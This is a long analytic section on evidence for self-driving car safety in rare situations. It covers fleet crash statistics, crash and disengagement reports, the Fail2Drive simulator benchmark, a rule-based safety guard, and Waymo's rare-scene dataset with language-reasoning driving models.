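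### How a fleet average hides a rare failure

Waymo argues that its low crash rates show that its cars can handle many of the challenging situations that people face. The argument holds for situations that come up often, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, but not for rare ones.

A fleet's rate of injury crashes is a sum over every kind of situation it meets:

injury rate = sum of (encounters per mile × chance of failure × chance that a failure injures someone).

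If a situation is very rare, or if failures in it seldom hurt anyone, its contribution stays small however often the car fails.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles. At Waymo's average rate it has 6.7 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had 37.7. Now add one rare scene, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash, which the fleet meets once every 100,000 miles, or 100 times in all. Suppose that one failure in 30 injures someone. (The figures for the rare scene are invented.)

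| Share of rare scenes the cars fail | Failures | Extra injury crashes | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| 30% | 30 | 1 | 80% |
| 100% | 100 | 3.3 | 73% |

Nobody should send a car into a scene that it gets wrong 30% of the time, but those failures barely change the fleet's average. A fleet that averages 6.7 crashes will often have four or nine by chance, which would hide the difference. Even a fleet that failed in that scene every time would still look much safer than human drivers. If the failures injure nobody, as has been true so far of Waymo's entries into closed lanes, the average does not change at all.

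Waymo's statistics therefore measure one safety requirement, avoiding collisions, mostly in familiar traffic. We would expect the low crash rate if safety generalized well, but also if only collision avoidance did.

### Searching crash reports for rare situations

Another approach is to look for unusual scenes in the crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated cars, usually with a written account of what happened. Espeland (2026), an NHTSA analyst, presented a review of 1,493 such crashes up to June 2025 and said it makes no safety claims. Reading so many accounts is slow. Teoh and colleagues call their hand-coding unsustainable as fleets grow, and several researchers have turned to language models.

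A University of California study, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, used language models in two ways to find edge cases, which are rare, complex and safety-critical scenes. One method searched the written accounts for high-risk words and phrases and for unusual descriptions. The other converted each account into standard variables, and a clustering program then grouped similar crashes so that small, odd groups stood out. Compared with ordinary crashes, the edge cases more often involved strange behavior by the other party, people outside vehicles, road irregularities, and automation that had disengaged.

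These results are useful for choosing test scenarios, but they are weaker evidence of what automated cars do badly. A search for high-risk phrases will return crashes with high-risk features. The reports also leave out situations that the cars handled without a crash, so a situation could appear often because cars encounter it often, because they handle it badly, or both.

The companies also write the accounts, which affects what a language model can find in them. Jang used a language model to code 2,450 incidents and checked its answers against the standard fields on the same forms, which the model had not been given. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model coded only seven of them that way, even though Jang had instructed it to judge by contact alone. Jang attributes this to how the companies worded the accounts.

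The written accounts also omit details. On 512 forms, a standard field named a police agency. In 46% of these cases, the model classified the crash as too minor to report to the police because the written account did not mention police. If companies omit police officers this often, a search for crashes near a police officer or a flagger may miss many. Teoh and colleagues add that nearly all the accounts contain redactions, and some companies redacted the whole text.

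Jang works around the lack of mileage data by comparing the kinds of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for automated cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. Both results held under several definitions of a reportable crash. But because these results are shares of crashes rather than crash rates, they can't show whether automated cars crash more or less often overall.

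An older study seems to suggest the opposite. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 of human-driven ones. According to Jang's summary, the automated vehicles did better in most matched scenarios, but their odds of an accident were 5.25 times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as high when turning.

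These figures don't prove that automated cars can't cope with low light. The sample mixes driverless cars with driver assistance systems, whose human drivers share responsibility for a crash. Accident records also don't show how many miles each kind of vehicle drove at dusk, so an unusual amount of driving then could explain some of the difference. The study is best read as a description of the technology as it was several years ago.

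Since June 2025, NHTSA has required reports of minor crashes only above a threshold of property damage. A drop in reported crashes after that date may therefore reflect the rule change rather than fewer crashes.

### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade from 2014, California also required companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year, including the cause, location and conditions. A disengagement meant that the system had detected a failure in its own technology or that safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For cars without a driver, it meant that safety required someone to switch the automation off.

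In principle, California's disengagement reports should be excellent evidence about rare situations, because they include failures that a human caught before any harm. The latest set covers December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the state, nearly half of them driverless (California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026)). But the DMV's summary describes the causes only as technology failures or "other concerns", which is too broad to separate a competence gap from a safety-specific failure.

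A crash in October 2021 shows how much detail a proper investigation can add. A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automation shutting down. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports NHTSA's finding that tiny rounding differences in the car's calculations had caused a diagnostic program to wrongly flag the car's estimated position as incorrect. The label "technology failure" would be accurate, but it would not distinguish this fault from a failure to detect a pedestrian.

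The California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. For example, suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they do so 100 times, but the car would have coped in 95 of those cases. The second tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 20 times, always with good reason. The second company's disengagement rate is one-fifth of the first's, but its cars failed four times as often. Ranking companies by this rate would also reward them for telling test drivers to intervene late, which is dangerous.

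Routes matter too, because a mile in a crowded city center contains many more difficult moments than a mile in a quiet suburb. The reports also omit simulation, testing in other states, and commercial service under a deployment permit. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly, so the reports probably omit most of its driving.

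Companies can learn more from a disengagement by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators, includes collisions that occurred in such simulations. Simulation separates needless takeovers from necessary ones, as long as it predicts other people's reactions well.

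Rules that California approved on 28 April 2026 replace disengagement reports with reports on mileage, system failures, hard braking and "vehicle immobilizations", though some provisions take effect later than others (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Commercial services must file most of these reports too, which closes the largest gap in the old system. Police can also send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV. These notices could become a useful record of violations that cause no crash, though only of those an officer sees.

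The new definition of an immobilization covers only cases where a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. Most of Waymo's long stops during San Francisco's power cut would not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

### How many clean encounters prove a fix

After a recall, a company often points out that the failure has not happened again. This is more reassuring the more chances the failure has had to recur.

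Suppose a car fails in a share *p* of its encounters with some situation, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n* when *n* is large.

If a car passes *n* flaggers without a mistake, the statistical rule of three lets us be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 / *n*. For 300 flaggers, that limit is about one in 100. A clean record never shows that the failure rate is zero. One failure in *n* encounters raises the upper limit to about 4.7 / *n*, and two raise it to about 6.3 / *n*.

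The same rule explains why it takes so many miles to prove that a car prevents deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on surface streets. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower, or about 215 million if it had one. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths and says it has not yet driven far enough for one. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, a fleet with the human rate would average about six fatal crashes and would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* explains that minor collisions can be compared over far fewer miles because they are much more frequent.

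A repair is best judged against the failure rate before it. Suppose a car used to fail in one of every 200 encounters. After 100 encounters without a failure since the repair, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, six times the old rate, so the clean record is almost no evidence that the repair worked. Showing any improvement takes about 600 clean encounters, and showing that the repair cut the rate to a tenth takes about 6,000. A fleet that meets the situation 3,000 times a week could gather 6,000 encounters in two weeks, but a fleet that meets it five times a month would need 100 years.

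The rule also works only if someone would have noticed a failure. If cameras or logs cover only a tenth of the encounters, only that tenth counts towards *n*. The encounters must also be independent, and several cars passing the same closed lane with the same software are closer to one test than several. Each significant software update weakens the evidence gathered before it.

Engineers can build up *n* much faster on a test track or in a simulator. But 600 clean runs past one staged closure are mainly evidence about that closure. To learn about closures in general, engineers would have to vary the layout, weather, traffic and signs in roughly the way they vary at real closures.

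### Failures that nobody records

Public records are also more likely to include failures that endanger people than failures that only delay the passenger. Police, reporters and regulators take an interest when a car hits someone or blocks an ambulance, but usually nobody files a report when it takes a needless detour around a parked van or hesitates for 20 seconds at an empty junction.

This bias could make safety appear to generalize worse than skill even if the two generalize equally well. Suppose a fleet's unfamiliar encounters produce 100 safety failures and 100 skill failures, such as getting stuck or choosing a bad route. If half of the safety failures but only 2% of the skill failures reach a public record, the public records will contain 50 safety failures and two skill failures. The nine cases in this report come from such records, so their mix of failures is not a fair sample.

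Some hesitation does show up in crash records, because a car that brakes for no good reason may get hit from behind. NHTSA investigated Cruise's cars in 2023 after complaints of inappropriate hard braking. The evidence for Waymo is mildly reassuring. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended its cars about 40% less often than they did human drivers' cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

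California's new braking reports will record more of these errors, because companies must name the type of object the car reacted to. But the requirement applies only to testing on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. A commercial robotaxi that brakes hard for a shadow on a residential street will still leave no public record unless something hits it.

Crash and disengagement records can also undercount safety failures, because many do no visible harm. Austin would have missed most of Waymo's violations without cameras on its school buses. For a fairer sample, operators could randomly draw, say, 1,000 encounters with lane closures from their logs, regardless of outcome, and have outside reviewers record whether the car recognized the closure, obeyed it and made reasonable progress.

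## A simulator test that pairs familiar and unfamiliar routes

When a car mishandles an unusual scene, public records rarely show how often it handles the ordinary version correctly. In a simulator, researchers can run both versions on the same stretch of road. Gerstenecker and colleagues did this with Fail2Drive, a test they released in April 2026. On average, seven driving models that had learned from data succeeded 22.8% less often when the route contained something unusual.

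Most of the failures look like gaps in driving skill, even those of a model that was given the true position of every object. In August 2026 another team added handwritten safety rules to a newer model and cut its failures on unfamiliar routes by about a third. The rules came with an extra check for obstacles, which makes the improvement less convincing evidence of a separate safety weakness.

### Two versions of the same road

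CARLA is a free driving simulator that many research groups use to compare models. Earlier CARLA tests mostly reused scenarios from the models' training, so a model could score well by memorizing them. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of new routes, which average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and traffic, but only one contains a rare element. For example, a pedestrian might step into the road on the familiar route and a deer on the unfamiliar one. The rare elements fall into 17 classes, and developers must not train on any of them.

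The pairs help answer one of the four questions, whether a car meets the same requirement in routine conditions, but some do this better than others. Comparing a deer with a pedestrian shows whether a car that yields to pedestrians also yields to deer. A completely blocked road, however, is paired with the same road left empty, and success on the empty road shows only that the car can follow it.

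### What the scores measure

Fail2Drive uses two standard scores. The driving score (DS) of a run, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

DS = percentage of the route completed × infraction factor.

The infraction factor starts at 1 and shrinks with collisions and traffic violations. The success rate (SR) is the percentage of runs in which the car completes the route without a serious infraction. Gerstenecker's team also reports the harmonic mean of the two,

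HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR),

which stays closer to the lower score than an ordinary average does. A driving score of 80 and a success rate of 20% give a harmonic mean of 32, not 50.

Because the driving score mixes progress with safety, it can reward dangerous driving. Suppose two parked cars close off a road halfway along a route. A car that stops and waits until time runs out scores 50. A car that shoves its way through and finishes scores 60, if the collision costs it 40% of its points. (The penalty is invented.)

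Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, staged this situation in CARLA. On gaps too narrow to pass, the model SimLingo hit the parked cars in every run and had an average score of 52.2, while the models that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. BridgeDrive also hit the cars in every run but averaged 36.1, so neither behaviour consistently scores higher.

The success rate avoids this problem if a car that waits can still finish. In Fail2Drive it can, because the obstacle on a fully blocked road disappears after 60 seconds. But neither score distinguishes a run that failed for lack of skill from one in which a skilful car ignored a safety requirement.

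### Success on familiar and unfamiliar routes

Gerstenecker's team tested each model with three random seeds, which vary details of the simulation, and averaged the results:

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
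| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The 22.8% headline figure is the average relative drop in success rate across the seven learned models. In absolute terms, their success rate fell by about 15 percentage points. Their driving scores fell by only about 9%, because a car that hits something still gets credit for the distance it covers.

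Newer models do better on both kinds of route, but they have improved much more on familiar ones. In results collected in *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026), BridgeDrive succeeds on 95.0% of familiar routes and 75.0% of unfamiliar ones. It fails 77% less often than TransFuser++ on familiar routes, but only 36% less often on unfamiliar ones. This resembles what Soares expects, but success on unfamiliar routes takes both skill and safety, so either could be lagging.

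In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also raised success rates on Fail2Drive. They added separately written driving skills and controllers around existing driving models, without retraining the models. However, they developed the last stage of their system on Fail2Drive, so its routes were no longer unfamiliar.

### Where the drops are largest

Gerstenecker's team sorted the 17 classes into four categories and compared the four strongest models, HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0:

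| What the unfamiliar route tests | Examples | Familiar partner | Average drop in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar behaviour | Blocked road, people walking in the lane | Same route without the hazard | 53.6% |
| Steering around obstacles | New objects, oddly parked cars, altered roadworks | Ordinary parked car or roadworks | 33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping | Animals, stickers on stop signs, braking car without brake lights | Ordinary version of the same hazard | 7.2% |
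| Ignoring irrelevant objects | Roadworks beside the lane, crowds on the pavement | Same route without the objects | About 4% |

The largest drop is in the category where the pairs are least informative about generalization. None of the familiar routes in that category contains the hazard, so they can't show whether the car would have stopped for a more ordinary hazard.

The slowing and stopping routes test safety more fairly, because the familiar route in each pair contains the same hazard in its usual form. The small drop on these routes suggests that a learned habit of slowing for things ahead carries over fairly well. Steering around obstacles, which takes more skill, carried over much worse. We might expect the opposite if safety generalized less well than skill.

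Stop signs are particularly relevant, since running one usually has no physical consequence. Three of the four models obeyed the signs just as well when snow or stickers partly covered them. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of runs. It still stopped, but farther from the line, and CARLA penalized it for that.

This is only weak evidence against the expectation that rules without physical feedback carry over worst, because these models learned largely by imitating an expert. Imitation training penalizes a model for running a stop sign whether or not doing so would cause a crash, so this training mostly lacks the asymmetry behind Yudkowsky's remark.

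Some failures in this category were clearly recognition errors. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. Other failures came from learning too narrowly which vehicles break the rules. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles take another car's right of way at a junction. When an ordinary car did so, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 crashed noticeably more often.

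### Blocked roads and picture walls

On the blocked-road routes, trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5% compared with the empty road. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but still did not stop reliably.

TransFuser++ marked a vehicle in its way while planning to drive on at full speed. The plan may not have used the marking, so the failure may not be specific to safety, even though it looks that way. The training routes also contained only obstacles that a car could get past. The models had learned to brake in other situations, but the routes included no examples of a closed road where the right response is to wait.

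The wall is an extreme version of the same test. It shows a full-size photograph of a road in four of five cases and plain bricks in the fifth. The harmonic mean for all four models fell from about 100 on the empty road to 0. In one run, SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle in the picture. In another, it reacted to the wall, tried to change lanes and crashed.

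The photograph explains some of the failures, but a harmonic mean of 0 implies that no run succeeded, so the models failed at the brick wall too. TransFuser++ also had lidar, which should detect a solid surface whatever is printed on it. A car that mistakes a wall for a road has a competence gap. When SimLingo reacted but tried to go around the wall, it had apparently detected an obstacle and chosen the wrong manoeuvre, which is also a competence gap.

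A third set of routes put pedestrians in the lane, walking ahead of the car. SimLingo hit them in 87% of runs. It often slowed down, but this did not prevent collisions when the pedestrians paused. Its written explanations for slowing described a car or cyclist that did not exist.

### Roadworks with missing parts

The altered construction sites are more informative because the familiar route in each pair also has a construction site. In the standard CARLA version, a large warning sign and a row of traffic cones mark the roadworks, and the car has to change lanes. Gerstenecker's team removed or replaced some of these objects.

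| Model | Change | Harmonic mean before | Harmonic mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Warning sign removed | 33.15 | 0 |
| SimLingo | Warning sign removed | 75.74 | 56.12 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Cones removed, sign kept | 100 | 0 |

PlanT 2.0 had handled the standard site perfectly. Without the cones, it no longer went around the site, even though a large sign still stood in its lane. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for any obstacle. In training the two rules gave the same result, just as reaching the coin and running to the right did in Langosco and colleagues' video game.

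Moving the coin in a few training levels helped that agent greatly, so adding a modest number of training routes with incomplete roadworks might fix much of this problem.

It is harder to say whether PlanT 2.0 lost a driving skill or stopped meeting a safety requirement, because on these routes a car must go around an obstacle both to avoid a collision and to make progress. The model failed at both.

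### Failing with the true positions

The simulator gives PlanT 2.0 a list of the objects around it with their true positions, instead of camera or lidar data. Its failures therefore can't come from glare, darkness or a missed detection, which are possible explanations for many of the real crashes.

PlanT 2.0 received the object's coordinates, but nothing in the results shows that it recognized that the object blocked the lane. It may have lacked the concept of free and occupied space that it needed to use those coordinates. The results therefore don't settle the first of the four questions, whether the system registered the hazard.

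PlanT 2.0 also made the opposite mistake of avoiding objects that were not in its way. When a single mailbox stood on the centre line, the model swerved widely and risked hitting other vehicles. It did the same for roadworks in the next lane. A system that understood the road but neglected safety would have no reason to swerve around harmless objects. Errors in both directions fit a competence gap, in which the system matches patterns instead of working out where it can drive.

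The rule-based expert works from the same kind of simulator data and succeeded on 95.3% of unfamiliar routes, compared with 58.0% for PlanT 2.0. This confirms that the data were sufficient, but it doesn't show that handwritten rules generalize better, because Gerstenecker's team had extended the expert to cover the new scenarios.

Bulat and colleagues ran the same expert on new routes where a vending machine stuck out into the lane. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, although there was always room to pass. Two of the learned models in that test had trained on the expert's demonstrations, and they also hit it every time.

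### A guard made of handwritten rules

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested whether explicit rules could prevent such failures without any retraining. They used TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++ that Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LEAD*. They left the model frozen, meaning that they changed none of its parameters, and placed a small program, the guard, between the model and the car's controls. The guard checks each command against five rules:

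1. Do not drive into an obstacle on the planned path.
2. Stay within an urban speed limit.
3. Stop for red lights.
4. Yield to pedestrians who are in the road ahead or about to enter it.
5. Do not steer so sharply at speed that the tyres lose their grip.

The collision rule starts from the distance the car needs to stop safely. For an obstacle that is standing still or moving away, this is

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*) − *w*² / (2*b*) + *v* × *t*,

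where *v* is the car's speed, *w* the obstacle's speed, *a* and *b* their braking rates, and *t* the delay before the brakes act. The first term is the car's own braking distance. The second is the distance the obstacle would still cover while braking, and the third is the distance the car covers before its brakes act. A car doing 10 m/s towards a parked van, with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, needs 10 + 2 = 12 metres. (These values are only an illustration.) If the obstacle is coming towards the car, the formula uses the speed at which the two are closing and leaves out the second term.

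Each rule then limits one control. The guard puts throttle and brake on a single scale, from 1 for full throttle to −1 for full braking. For a red light, it calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line, √(2*ad*), where *d* is now the distance left. With 6.4 metres left and braking of 5 m/s², that is 8 m/s. If the car is doing 10 m/s, the command must be negative, and the excess speed determines how hard the car must brake. If the limit is −0.5, the guard replaces a gentle acceleration command from TFv6 with −0.5 but leaves a braking command of −0.8 unchanged.

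In general, the guard picks the allowed command closest to the model's proposal. If the model proposes throttle-brake value *u*₀ and steering *s*₀, the guard finds the allowed pair (*u*, *s*) that minimizes

(*u* − *u*₀)² + (*s* − *s*₀)².

Each rule limits only one of the two controls, so this amounts to cutting each control back to its own limit. The guard can slow the car or make a turn less sharp, but it can't steer around anything.

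The guard gets most of its information from TFv6, which outputs detected objects, a map of the scene and its planned path. The guard also reads the radar and treats any solid object on the planned path as an obstacle, so it can catch animals, debris and walls that TFv6 does not recognize. Checking only the planned path avoids many of the false alarms that lead car designers to filter out stationary radar reflections, but a real car would still get reflections from bridges and metal plates along its path.

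### What the guard changed

The guard helped on unfamiliar routes and did slight harm on familiar ones:

| Score | Familiar, without guard | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, without guard | Unfamiliar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of runs to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the share of runs in which CARLA penalized the car for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Driving slowly evidently doesn't count against the success rate, since otherwise so many runs could not have succeeded. It lowers the driving score, which is why that score hardly changed while the success rate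 rose by 10.6 points.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that long-tail tests should treat cautious stops and collisions as separate kinds of outcome instead of weighting them differently in one score. That would make results like these much easier to interpret, but would still leave open how much delay from cautious stops is acceptable.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the scores without the guard come from Fail2Drive's public leaderboard rather than a new run alongside the guarded version. CARLA's results can also vary between identical runs. Bulat and colleagues ran the same command twice and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Each figure in the table averages 300 runs, so the gain on unfamiliar routes, about 32 extra successes, is probably real. The loss on familiar routes is three runs and could easily be chance.

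### Whether the guard reveals a separate safety weakness

There is a good argument that TFv6's failures were specific to safety. The model already output most of what the guard needed, including red lights, pedestrians and its own planned path. Simple rules turned that information into safer commands without improving the model's driving skill. If the model had the information and could brake, it failed because it didn't reliably use the information to decide when to brake, which is close to the definition of a safety-specific failure.

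The radar check weakens this argument. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues give two examples of the guard succeeding, one with an unfamiliar object and one with a picture wall. In both, they credit the radar check with detecting an obstacle that the camera-based detection had missed, so the guard was making up for a gap in competence. The paper reports no results with the radar check switched off, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from applying rules to hazards that TFv6 had already detected.

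Nor does the contrast between the two kinds of route show that the guard was correcting a problem specific to unfamiliar situations. TFv6 failed in only 6.7% of familiar runs, so the guard had little to fix there. Suppose it rescues a share *r* of the failing runs on both kinds of route and, by stopping when it shouldn't, spoils a fixed share *c* of all runs. The published results then require

29.3 × *r* − *c* = 10.6 and 6.7 × *r* − *c* = −1.0,

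which gives *r* ≈ 51% and *c* ≈ 4.4 percentage points. A guard that was equally good at rescuing runs on familiar and unfamiliar routes would produce exactly this pattern.

Similar rules have not helped every model. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes tests with another model, SparseDriveV2. A program that rejected unsafe paths cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar routes. But the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0%, because the car often had no better option than to brake and stay stopped. It rose to 83.4% once the system could also correct its picture of the scene and plan a way out, such as reversing and going around. With perfect scene data from the simulator, the success rate was 90.3%.

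SparseDriveV2 mainly lacked accurate perception of the scene and a wider choice of manoeuvres, both of which are matters of driving skill. A rule against collisions made it safer but couldn't make it drive well in unfamiliar situations.

These experiments ran in a simulator whose graphics and physics are only roughly realistic. Gerstenecker and colleagues say that doing well in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on real roads. Failures in the simulator may not carry over to robotaxis either, since commercial developers train on far more varied data and may already have safety checks, as Waymo does. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how learned drivers can fail than of how often robotaxis fail.

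### The missing infraction figures

Neither Gerstenecker's team nor Patiño Idarraga's published a full breakdown of infractions for both familiar and unfamiliar routes, which a direct comparison of skill and safety needs. It would show how often a model hit something or ran a red light or stop sign on each kind of route, and how often it got stuck, timed out or lost its way. If collisions and traffic violations became much more common on unfamiliar routes while the other failures stayed about the same, that would be good evidence that safety had generalized less well than skill.

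The Fail2Drive results include only a few figures of this kind, such as SimLingo's stop-sign violations. The guard experiment has a breakdown with and without the guard, but it does not separate the two kinds of route, and it probably covers only the unfamiliar ones. Without the guard, the three kinds of collision add up to 26% of runs, while TFv6 failed in only 18% of runs across both kinds of route. The figures can't be averages over both kinds of route unless many runs involved more than one kind of collision.

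### Separating the choice to go from the ability to pass

Bulat and colleagues address the question more directly. In each test, they change one quantity, such as the width of a gap, in small steps. At each step, they record how often the car tries to pass and how often it passes without touching anything. Some gaps are too narrow to pass through, so a car that always tries can't score well.

Between parked cars, TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs where the gap was too narrow, though it also failed to drive through in 8 of the 24 runs where it would have fitted. But when it had to turn left across oncoming traffic, it waited instead of turning at only 6 of the 29 gaps that the researchers had classed as too short. So a model's caution in one setting may not carry over to another. The failure is not clearly specific to safety, though, because TFv6 also crashed in some of the easy gaps, which suggests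 that it was bad at judging the timing.

They then tested a warehouse robot before and after further training. The original robot often waited in front of gaps between stacks of cartons, and it stopped in all 15 attempts where the gap was too narrow. The researchers retrained it on demonstrations from two other layouts. Afterwards it passed cleanly through every gap that was wide enough, including those between the cartons, which the retraining had not included. It also drove into the cartons in all 15 attempts where the gap was too narrow.

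Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what Soares describes, because the robot's new skill carried over to an unfamiliar layout while its restraint disappeared. But the robot did not stop at the narrow gaps in the other two layouts before or after it trained on them, so it was not following a safety requirement in familiar places and dropping it in unfamiliar ones. The original robot's restraint was also cruder than it looked. When the gap between the cartons was wide enough, it got through in only 11 of 35 attempts, mostly because it waited there too.

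## Recorded rare scenes and driving models that reason in words

Most of the simulator failures looked like gaps in driving skill. If rare failures on real roads have the same cause, training models on broader information about the world should reduce them. A network that has learned what floods look like from web pictures and text might handle one even if its driving data included none.

Researchers have tested this on two collections of rare scenes recorded on real roads. Broad knowledge seems to help, but only once a model has also trained on driving. Many newer models write out their reasoning before choosing a path, and the path often doesn't match what they wrote.

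### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings that Waymo released for research. Each is 20 seconds of footage from eight cameras. Examples on Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page include a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car coming the wrong way at 70 mph.

Waymo found such scenes by running automated searches over its driving logs. In a check on 6.39 million miles of logs, the search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, which leaves 0.03% of all driving. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page with the competition rules, gives 0.003%, but the mileage supports the higher figure.)

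The recordings fall into 11 groups: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, debris, special vehicles, a hand-picked set called Spotlight, and others. Several groups contain situations similar to those in which Waymo's own robotaxis have failed. The debris group includes flooded roads as well as animals and furniture. The special vehicles are mostly emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over.

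A model receives the camera images up to a critical moment, the car's recent movement and a command to go left, right or straight. It must then plan the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored three possible paths for that moment. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if several problems occur together. The model's path earns

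score = *s* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0),

where *s* is the score of the rated path it matches and *d* is its distance from that path, as a multiple of the distance the rules allow. No path scores below 4. The penalty for straying is steep, since a path 40% beyond the allowed distance from a perfect one already gets the minimum.

This rater feedback score mixes skill with safety. A path that breaks a traffic law but is otherwise perfect can get 8, and one that would run over a pedestrian gets the same 4 as a harmless wrong turn. An average of 8.1 could mean fairly good paths in every scene, or perfect paths in 69% of scenes and paths that get the minimum score of 4 in the rest.

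### The best results so far

Waymo ran a competition on these scenes in 2025 and has kept the leaderboard open since, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. Seo and Joa (2026) report the highest published score, 8.135, in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* They used NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that reasons in words, and adjusted how strongly the words influenced its path.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMA*, held the previous record and compared these models:

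| Model | Uses language | Score, all groups | Score, Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveMA, larger version | Yes | 8.079 | 7.169 |
| DriveMA, smaller version | Yes | 8.060 | 7.251 |
| RAP | No | 8.043 | 7.204 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 | 6.893 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.557 | 6.944 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 | 6.670 |

Every model does 0.6 to 1.1 points worse on Spotlight. Zheng and colleagues don't give separate scores for any other group, so their comparison can't show whether models have improved more on debris or on emergency vehicles.

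*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded driving, done partly by people and partly by Waymo's software, scores 8.13 on a separate set of these scenes. By this measure, the leading models' plans are now about as good as the recorded driving.

Rowe and colleagues also tested how much broad knowledge contributes. A general vision-language model with no special training in driving scored 5.59, and a larger version scored 5.40, both close to the minimum. After training on 94 hours of driving with written captions, the smaller model scored 8.12. Leaving out the captions reduced this to 7.94. A version trained only on driving in Japan still scored 7.74 on the American scenes, so much of what it had learned carried over.

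General knowledge alone was therefore far from enough, and language added a modest amount on top of driving experience. Having the model write out its reasoning during the test didn't help (8.08). RAP scored high without any language, which also suggests that language contributes only modestly.

### How Alpamayo writes a rationale and plans a path

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces words and movements. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that works in two stages. In the first, a vision-language model processes the camera images and the car's recent movement, then writes a short rationale, such as that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers.

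A second network, called the action expert, then produces the path. It starts with random numbers and turns them, in ten small steps, into 64 pairs of values for acceleration and curvature. Each pair covers a tenth of a second, so the path lasts 6.4 seconds. At each step,

new values = old values + 0.1 × *v*,

where *v* is the network's estimate of the direction from random noise towards sensible driving. The network learns this direction from recorded drives that NVIDIA has mixed with noise.

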